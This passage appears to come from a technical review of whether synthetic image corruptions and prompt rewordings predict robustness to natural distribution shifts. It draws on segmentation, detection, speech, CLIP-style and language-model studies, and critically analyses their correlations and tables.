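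### Street scenes in fog, snow, rain and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Road and sky fill much of a street scene, so a network could label most pixels correctly and still miss every pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually report the mean intersection over union, or mIoU, which gives every class equal weight. For class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_c$ the number of pixels of that class it misses. With $C$ classes,

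$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}.$$

Suppose cars cover 100 pixels, and the network labels 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. It mislabels 10 pixels as car and misses 20 car pixels, so its score for cars is 80/(80 + 10 + 20), or 73%.

All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, whose 5,000 images show 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The networks cover 26 combinations of a segmentation architecture and a backbone, the part that extracts features. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for such tasks.

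The images of real bad weather came from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. Nearly half of its roughly 8,000 images show fog, rain, snow or night. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) notes that ACDC's makers collected the images in much the same way as those in Cityscapes, which should keep other differences small. ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear-weather image of the same place.

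The table shows how closely mIoU on corrupted images followed mIoU on real ones. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 26 combinations as independent, when many share a backbone or an architecture.

| Corrupted images | Real images | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 75% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 58% |
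| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 7% |

The two weakest results have plausible explanations. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the simulated fog does not depend on distance. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, whereas night makes them darker and adds headlights and glare.

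Agnihotri and colleagues also define a worst-case measure, the Generalization Ability Measure. For a network $f$ at severity 3, it is the lowest of the 15 scores:

$$\mathrm{GAM}_3(f) = \min_{c}\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{c,3}(f).$$

A network's score on its hardest corruption correlates slightly better with mIoU on ACDC than its mean score across corruptions does. But the two measures also correlate very closely with each other, so they rank the networks in much the same way. If one corruption were the hardest for every network, the first measure would be the score on that corruption.

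### How reliable the proxy is

The results of Agnihotri and colleagues support the claim that average performance under corruption is a fairly good way to rank a varied collection of networks by average performance in bad weather. Their own conclusion is broader: that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and researchers do not need to photograph real shifts. If the networks' mIoU on ACDC had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions based on the average over corruptions would typically miss by about 6.5 points.

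The results are less encouraging for someone who cares about one condition. Performance on artificial fog explains only 12% of the variation in performance on real fog, even though it is the obvious test for a developer choosing a network for foggy roads. Artificial frost is a better predictor, but Agnihotri and colleagues could find that out only by testing the networks on real fog. With 15 corruptions and four real conditions, there are 60 pairs, and some would correlate well by chance in a sample of this size.

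The main analysis also does not adjust for clean performance. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models, repeats the comparison with ACDC, again without an adjustment. Neither analysis therefore shows whether mIoU under corruption adds information to clean mIoU. That depends on how closely clean mIoU correlates with mIoU under corruption and with mIoU on ACDC. If both correlations were 0.87, the partial correlation between mIoU under corruption and mIoU on ACDC would be about 0.01, and the 0.759 would reflect only that networks that do well on clean images also do well on the other two. If clean mIoU correlated at 0.6 with mIoU on ACDC and at 0.7 with mIoU under corruption, the partial correlation would be about 0.59.

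Other studies give reasons to expect either result. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) tested segmentation networks on almost 400,000 images and found that robustness to corruption mostly rises with clean performance. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also reports a positive correlation. These findings make it more likely that corruption error is redundant with clean error.

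However, networks with similar clean mIoU can perform very differently in bad weather. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) compared older ResNet-based networks with newer designs, all trained on Cityscapes. SETR and Segmenter, two transformer networks, were among the best on ACDC but not significantly better than the ResNet networks on Cityscapes. Moving from Cityscapes to ACDC roughly tripled the error of the ResNet networks and doubled that of the newer ones.

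Corruption error could well reveal this advantage, because transformer backbones also do much better under corruption in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. But a developer already knows which architecture a network uses. Of Agnihotri and colleagues' 26 combinations, 11 use a ResNet backbone, and most of the others use newer designs. The correlation of 0.759 may largely reflect the difference between these groups. If so, corruption error would be less useful for choosing between two transformers.

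### Artificial rain and real rain

If resemblance to a natural shift made a corruption useful, artificial rain should predict performance in real rain better than it predicts performance in other conditions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for segmentation networks that provides a test. The organisers scored nearly 100 submissions on ACDC and on altered Cityscapes images. Some of the altered images had artificial raindrops on the lens, some had light flares, and some had random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement. The table gives the correlations between scores, and its last row shows how well real rain predicts the other real conditions.

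| Test images | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial raindrops | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Artificial light flares | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Random backgrounds | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Real rain | 0.92 | – | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Artificial raindrops are the worst of the three predictors of real rain, and they predict fog and snow better than rain. One reason may be that raindrops on a lens are only a small part of how rain changes a street scene, since rain also makes roads shiny and skies dark. Replacing the road surface with something unfamiliar may test whether a network can still recognise a road whose appearance has changed, even though the result looks nothing like weather.

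Real rain and real snow have the highest correlation in the table, at 0.97. This fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that held-out shifted data are the best predictor of natural-shift error. Night is harder to predict from any of these test sets.

These correlations are higher than those of Agnihotri and colleagues, but they are based on a different measure, the organisers' score, which combines mIoU with five measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The confidence measures can dominate this score. One large network had an average mIoU of 77.6% with a simple final layer and 78.2% with a more elaborate one called Mask2Former. With Mask2Former, the network's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely, so its combined score was lower both on ACDC (49.1 against 67.7) and on images with artificial raindrops (60.1 against 73.2). Such differences raise the correlation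 between the two scores without showing that either predicts mistakes. Vu and colleagues also do not adjust for performance on unaltered Cityscapes images.

### Detectors trained on repainted pictures

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested whether a change in training that helps object detectors with corruptions also helps them in real bad weather. These detectors draw a box around each object and name it. The researchers trained three versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN, one on ordinary pictures, one on pictures repainted by style transfer (which changes textures but not shapes), and one on both together.

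They tested detectors trained on Cityscapes with the 15 corruptions and with carefully simulated fog. They trained other detectors on BDD100K pictures taken in clear weather or by day, and tested them on pictures taken in rain, in snow or at night. The table gives average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and places the boxes more accurately.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Repainted only | Both |
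|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, thickest simulated fog | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear weather | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of picture barely changed the clean scores but improved every score under corruption or bad conditions. Michaelis and colleagues take this as evidence that their corruption benchmark predicts performance under natural distortions. The direction of these changes supports them, since the clean scores would have predicted no improvement.

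The improvement was much smaller in real conditions than in synthetic ones. Average precision rose by 5.0 points under the corruptions and 7.5 in simulated fog, but by 0.4 in real rain, 0.6 in real snow and 1.0 at night. In the thickest simulated fog, the new training recovered about two fifths of what the ordinary detector had lost, compared with about a seventh in real snow and an eighth at night. The fog is another synthetic corruption, because software added it to clear photographs, although Michaelis and colleagues present it as a test of real-world distortion. The gains in real conditions are small enough that differences between training runs might account for some of them.

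The rain pictures were also an easy test. Many of the pictures labelled as rainy show only wet roads, and the ordinary detector lost just 0.2 points on them, which left little for any measure of robustness to predict.

By contrast, training on repainted pictures alone raised the Cityscapes score under corruption by 2.5 points but lowered the clean score by 7.9. On BDD100K, it lowered the scores in real rain, in snow and at night by 4.7 to 6.6 points. Choosing between these two training methods by clean error on Cityscapes would therefore have given better results in real bad weather than choosing by corruption error. The comparison is indirect, because Michaelis and colleagues did not measure corruption error for the BDD100K detectors.

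Michaelis and colleagues also tested nine ready-made detectors on COCO, a general collection of photographs. The detectors' clean and corrupted average precision correlate at 0.97, or 0.85 without the strongest detector. Detectors with similar clean scores can still differ under corruption. Two with clean scores of 41.2 and 41.3 scored 20.7 and 23.4 on corrupted images, and the one that did better had a stronger backbone. They did not test these detectors in real weather, so it is unknown whether the difference would appear there too.

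Training on synthetic weather can bring larger gains, depending on the method. *Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Kerim, Chamone and colleagues, 2022) reports that simply adding synthetic images to the training data brings only small gains in bad weather and may harm performance in good weather. Modifying a segmentation network so that it also learned to recognise the weather and time of day raised mIoU on ACDC by 14 points and kept it at 75% on Cityscapes. Rothmeier also found that detectors improved in bad weather after fine-tuning on synthetic fog, snow and rain. However, *WeatherProof* (2024) cites earlier studies in which training on synthetic weather left a gap in performance.

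### Spoken commands in noise

Background noise is the counterpart of image corruption in speech recognition, and software can add it just as easily. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 networks to recognise one-second spoken commands. The networks used five architectures and had between 20,000 and 37 million parameters. They trained each one on about 25 hours of audio from Google Speech Commands, a public dataset of 35 commands.

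They trained the models on clean speech and on four altered versions of it. Three versions contained environmental noise (such as engines), impulsive noise (explosions and gunshots) or both. The speech ranged from 25 decibels louder than the noise to 5 decibels quieter. The fourth version used SpecAugment, which hides parts of the sound and changes its speed.

The noisy tests mix the ordinary test recordings with noise from three sources: the noise recordings used in training, other recordings of the same kinds of noise, and MUSAN, a separate public collection. Two more tests are natural shifts, using speech from different speakers in other collections, Common Voice and one from Texas Instruments. The table gives the lowest error rates any model reached with an ordinary representation of the sound as input.

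| Test | Clean training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean commands | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Noise used in training | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| New recordings of the same kinds of noise | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| MUSAN noise | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Texas Instruments speech | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Common Voice speech | 2.8% | 5.4% |

Training with noise cut the error under all three kinds of noise by at least half and slightly lowered clean error, but the error on Common Voice, which has new speakers, nearly doubled. Choosing models by either clean error or corruption error would therefore have favored the ones that did worse on new speakers.

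The averages over all 40 models show the same pattern. Baranger and Maison add the change in clean accuracy to the change in accuracy on another test set and call the sum Fairness. For models trained with both kinds of noise, the sum was +0.16 for the noise used in training, −0.05 for Texas Instruments speech and −0.09 for Common Voice. The change in clean accuracy is the same in all three sums, so the change in accuracy on Common Voice was 25 points lower than the change in the noise used in training. SpecAugment had the smallest sum for that noise, +0.05, but it was the only method with positive sums on both sets of new speakers, though neither was above 0.01.

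The Common Voice results look better on their other measure, Robustness. It divides a model's original gap between clean and shifted accuracy by its gap after the new training, subtracts 1, and averages the result over the models. Training with environmental noise gave an average of 30.41, which Baranger and Maison interpret as greater robustness. But the ratio becomes very large when a model's new gap is close to zero, so a few models can dominate the average. A gap can also shrink because clean accuracy falls.

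For models trained on clean speech, clean accuracy predicted accuracy in familiar noise fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.71). For models trained with noise, $R^2$ rose above 0.87, which leaves less variation for corruption error to explain. Baranger and Maison do not test whether the remaining variation predicts accuracy on new speakers.

Switching to input features from HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech, reduced the lowest error on Common Voice to 2.0%, even with noise training. The experiment changed both the features and the training data, so it doesn't show that noise training helped with new speakers.

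In the study, noise robustness mostly did not carry over to other shifts. All the noisy tests used mixtures made by software, so it remains unclear how well results on them predict performance in a noisy car or factory. People also speak differently when it is loud, which adding noise to a calm recording cannot reproduce.

### How much resemblance helps

Corruption error is more likely to be a useful proxy for robustness to a natural shift when the corruption resembles that shift, but it is still not dependable. The evidence is strongest for blur, where the link holds after controlling for clean error. For weather, the raw correlations are often high, but the segmentation studies do not show how much of the correlation is explained by clean performance. The detector experiments suggest that a large improvement on corrupted images may bring only a small improvement on real roads.

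Human judgement of resemblance is also a poor way to choose the corruption. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that artificial snow looks unlike real snow, yet it was their best match. A better guide may be whether the corruption and the natural shift affect a network's features in similar ways, which Mintun and colleagues measured for artificial distortions. ACDC's paired images might allow the same measurement for real weather, although *WeatherProof* found inconsistencies between the images in some pairs. If real fog moved the features in nearly the same direction as artificial frost, a developer could choose frost as the test without labelling any foggy images.

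## Models pretrained on web-scale data

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on ImageNet or another dataset, and their clean error was measured on test images from that same dataset. Many newer vision models are trained on images from the web instead. A well-known example is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021 and trained on hundreds of millions of images with their captions. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for text, and training brings each image's numbers close to those of its caption. To sort images into ImageNet's classes, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the image by this measure. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

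A model pretrained on web-scale data learned from pictures that came from outside ImageNet, so its error on ImageNet's test images is not clean error in the usual sense. Its corruption error also has a different meaning, because the web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and the training data may already include the corruptions in the test.

### Clean error with more than one training set

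*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. Extra training data had brought much smaller gains in the 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues show why much of this advantage disappears once ImageNet accuracy is no longer the only control. They used ImageNetV2 to test networks trained on ImageNet and CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The CLIP models generally did better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly did worse than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. Models tend to score lower on pictures unlike their training data, so predicting a model's shifted accuracy from its score on such pictures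 gives too low a figure.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean test sets at once. If a model has accuracy $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, the baseline is

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\bigl(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\bigr),$$

where expit reverses the logit and a regression over all the models supplies $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$. YFCC has no class labels, and neither does LAION, a larger collection of captioned web pictures, so Shi and colleagues took labels from captions that matched an ImageNet class. They fitted the baseline to models trained on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two.

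The table shows results for 107 models trained on ImageNet, 15 million LAION pictures, or both. The last two columns give the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

| Natural shift | $R^2$, ImageNet control | $R^2$, both controls | LAION models, ImageNet control | LAION models, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 points | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
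| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The second control also reduced the effective robustness of LAION-trained models on ImageNet-R, from 39.8 points to 7.5. Shi and colleagues had downloaded these models and left them out of the fit.

ImageNet accuracy alone leaves 78% of the variation on ImageNet-R unexplained, so any measure that happens to separate web-trained models from the rest will appear to add information. Corruption error could appear useful for this reason when tested on a mixed collection of models. With both controls, a further measure could raise $R^2$ by at most 0.018 on ImageNet-R and 0.094 on ObjectNet.

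However, the LAION test set may contain drawings and other renditions, and so partly measure the same skill as ImageNet-R. The second control would then explain where CLIP's advantage comes from, but that advantage would be just as useful to someone classifying drawings. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the usual natural-shift sets are still out of distribution for web-trained models. Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be applied to models with private training data.

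Other evidence suggests that the robustness comes from the data rather than the training method. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust to five natural shifts than supervised ImageNet models, but CLIP models pretrained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet pictures with text, are not. Fine-tuning the robust models on ImageNet removes some of their advantage.

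### Better on natural shifts but not on corruptions

If corruption error measured general robustness, CLIP's gains on natural shifts should come with gains on ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot CLIP models with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture. The natural-shift column below shows each model's average accuracy on seven test sets.

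| Architecture | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, CLIP | Natural shifts, standard | Natural shifts, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 38.1% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 62.3% | 39.8% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 53.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 58.8% | 62.3% |

CLIP does better on the natural shifts in every row despite much lower ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it did no better than the standard models. Someone choosing a model by ImageNet error or corruption error would therefore not have chosen CLIP for these shifts.

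CLIP's average advantage is uneven across test sets. With ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, CLIP was more accurate than the standard model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but less accurate on the other five sets. All four CLIP models were less accurate than their standard counterparts on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets may explain some of its success.

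Self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, allow another comparison. *DINOv2* (2023) tested several pretrained networks by training only a final linear layer on ImageNet. Lower is better in the ImageNet-C column, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
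| iBOT, large | ImageNet-22k | 43.9 | 51.0% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| OpenCLIP, very large | 2 billion captioned pictures | 45.3 | 87.8% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million pictures | 54.4 | 53.7% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
| DINO, base | ImageNet | 56.6 | 37.0% | 25.5% | 23.9% |
| MAE, huge | ImageNet | 61.4 | 34.4% | 21.9% | 10.2% |

The first two models have almost the same corruption error on ImageNet-C but are 37 points apart on ImageNet-R. The small DINOv2 model is slightly more accurate than iBOT on renditions and sketches, although its corruption error is over 10 points higher. The comparison shows how poorly corruption error can predict robustness to natural shifts when pretraining data differ. It does not show how much corruption error adds to clean error, because it does not hold clean accuracy or model size fixed.

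The gap is smaller among the strongest models of 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its self-supervised model has the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it is only comparable to SigLIP 2 and PE, which were trained on captioned images. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it is slightly behind PE.

### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on anything new. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures that looked like ImageNet-C. They also measured each test set's distance from LAION in the feature space of a CLIP model, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for their own test set, LAION-C.

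LAION-C applies six deliberately strange distortions, each at five intensities, to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The resulting dataset has about 131,000 images, and random guessing would score 6%. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The last column of the table gives the highest accuracy among the models whose detailed scores they list.

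| Distortion | What the software does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
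| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Overall, the best model scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The models' large lead on stickers may come partly from the background, since the stickers cover about 92% of the object at the highest intensity.

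Li and colleagues also treat the low scores as evidence that LAION-C is further from the training data. The scores alone are weak evidence, since a test can also be hard because it hides the object. However, the LAION-C pictures retain enough information to classify. Training one large model on the distortions raised its average LAION-C accuracy from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures from the 16 classes fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

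LAION-C separates some models that ImageNet-C does not. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two tests had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means the tests order roughly one pair of models in six differently. Li and colleagues also report that the scores of nine models pretrained on LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older test sets. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between the five corruption intensities, which they included in the calculation. The overall scores of the four LAION-pretrained models in their detailed results have a standard deviation of only 10 points.

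Across the 16 vision models with detailed results, ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.95 with LAION-C accuracy and explains about 90% of its variation. But two ViT-B models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (85.4% and 85.5%) score 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. It is unknown whether the second model would also do better on real photographs.

Corruption error can be a useful predictor even when the model has seen similar corruptions in training. For example, error on artificial blur could still predict error on real blurry photographs after a model has trained on millions of them. However, familiarity with the corruptions makes a low ImageNet-C error weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar inputs. It could also make the errors of good models more alike, leaving less variation to predict from.

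Zero-shot CLIP did no better on ImageNet-C than standard models, so having blurred and noisy pictures in the training data doesn't guarantee a low corruption error. Li and colleagues found strong ImageNet-C results for web-trained models, but many of their models had further training on ImageNet, and several were much larger than the CLIP models in the earlier comparison. Either difference might explain the strong results.

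### What paired answers reveal

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) compares each model's answer on a clean image with its answer on an altered copy. This shows which images the change affected, which average errors before and after the change do not. The paper covers 44 classifiers, including 35 trained on images paired with text (such as SigLIP 2 and PE), DINOv3, and a few supervised networks such as ResNet-50.

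The altered copies include new photographs of ImageNet pictures, some displayed on a screen and shot under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings, others printed on paper and shot under 162 combinations. These recaptures fall between a corruption and a natural shift because a real camera causes the changes, but the researchers staged them, and the objects, poses and backgrounds stay the same.

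| Clean answer, then recaptured answer | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 65.3% | 25.5% |
| Right, then wrong | 24.2% | 64.0% |
| Wrong, then right | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong both times, same answer | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong both times, different answers | 5.0% | 8.7% |

Average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 66.9% on screen recaptures. Paired answers show that 24.2% of pictures went from right to wrong and about 1.6% from wrong to right. From the two averages alone, the share that went from right to wrong could have been anywhere between 22.6% and 33.1%.

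Pairing also reveals changes in confidence that don't affect accuracy. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, set so that the system accepts answers for about 80% of clean pictures. On 9.9% of the screen recaptures, the model remained right but its confidence fell below the threshold, so a user would lose those correct answers. On another 1.4%, an accepted correct answer became an accepted mistake.

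Wei and colleagues used artificial corruptions to predict which pictures a model would misclassify when they were recaptured. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to each picture and averaged the probability the model gave the correct class. Among pictures the model originally got right, they took the fifth with the lowest averages. In mild conditions, where models averaged at least 40% accuracy, this fifth contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. The fifth with the lowest confidence on the clean pictures contained 58% and 36%. The corruption-based ranking did better for all 44 models.

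The improvement depends on using each picture's own corruption score. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture in the same class, the ranking became little better than chance. Even with the correct scores, the ranking was close to chance for prints in the harshest conditions.

Wei and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy on mild recaptures, first from its clean accuracy alone and then with a set of added measures that included its accuracy on corrupted pictures. They fitted each prediction on groups of models other than the model's own. Adding the measures reduced the average prediction error from 4.87 points to 2.69 for screens and from 6.62 to 3.03 for prints, and both 95% intervals for the improvement exclude zero.

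This is good evidence that adding tests on corrupted pictures to clean accuracy can improve predictions of robustness when the real change involves light and camera settings. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from corruption error, because the added measures also include the models' confidence on clean and corrupted pictures. The clean accuracies also all come from ImageNet pictures, so some of the improvement may reflect differences in pretraining data that, as Shi and colleagues showed, a single clean test set cannot capture.

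Pairing mattered less for predicting the accuracy of whole models than for choosing pictures. Adding paired measures to the most complete set of unpaired ones cut the prediction error by another 1.1 points for prints but did not clearly reduce it for screens.

### Language models and rewording

For a language model, the closest counterpart to a synthetic corruption is a change to the prompt that preserves its meaning. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. They asked 100 questions from each dataset in 24 ways each, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two settings for the randomness of the output and three levels of added noise, such as tabs in place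 of spaces.

Their main measure is output consistency. If $m(x_i^v)$ is the model's answer to version $v$ of question $i$, the consistency over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\bigl[m(x_i^{v}) = m(x_i^{v'}) \text{ for all versions } v, v'\bigr].$$

This is a strict standard. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, would get all 24 right only 48% of the time. The models were 95% to 97% accurate on the film reviews, and they gave the same answer every time on 81% to 94% of the questions.

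Across all models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness to rewording comes mainly from mastering a task and deserves less separate attention. Similarly, corruption error in vision mostly follows clean error.

Much of the 92.4%, however, reflects differences between tasks. About 87% of the variation in performance is between the six datasets, whose average scores range from 45% to 97%, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. Models with nearly equal performance can still differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. A developer could not have used accuracy to identify the more consistent model.

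Consistency under rewording measures whether a model repeats its answer, even if that answer is wrong. The reworded questions also do not come from a new source, so consistency does not measure natural-shift error. The study therefore covers only the relation between ordinary performance and robustness to artificial changes, and cannot show whether consistency helps predict errors under a natural shift.

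A weak model can look robust because it fails consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed earlier results on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, using a robustness measure that is higher when a model's scores are more stable. The least accurate of the 14 models answered only 4% of the questions correctly but had the highest robustness score, 63%. The correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.11 across all 14 models and 0.61 without that one.
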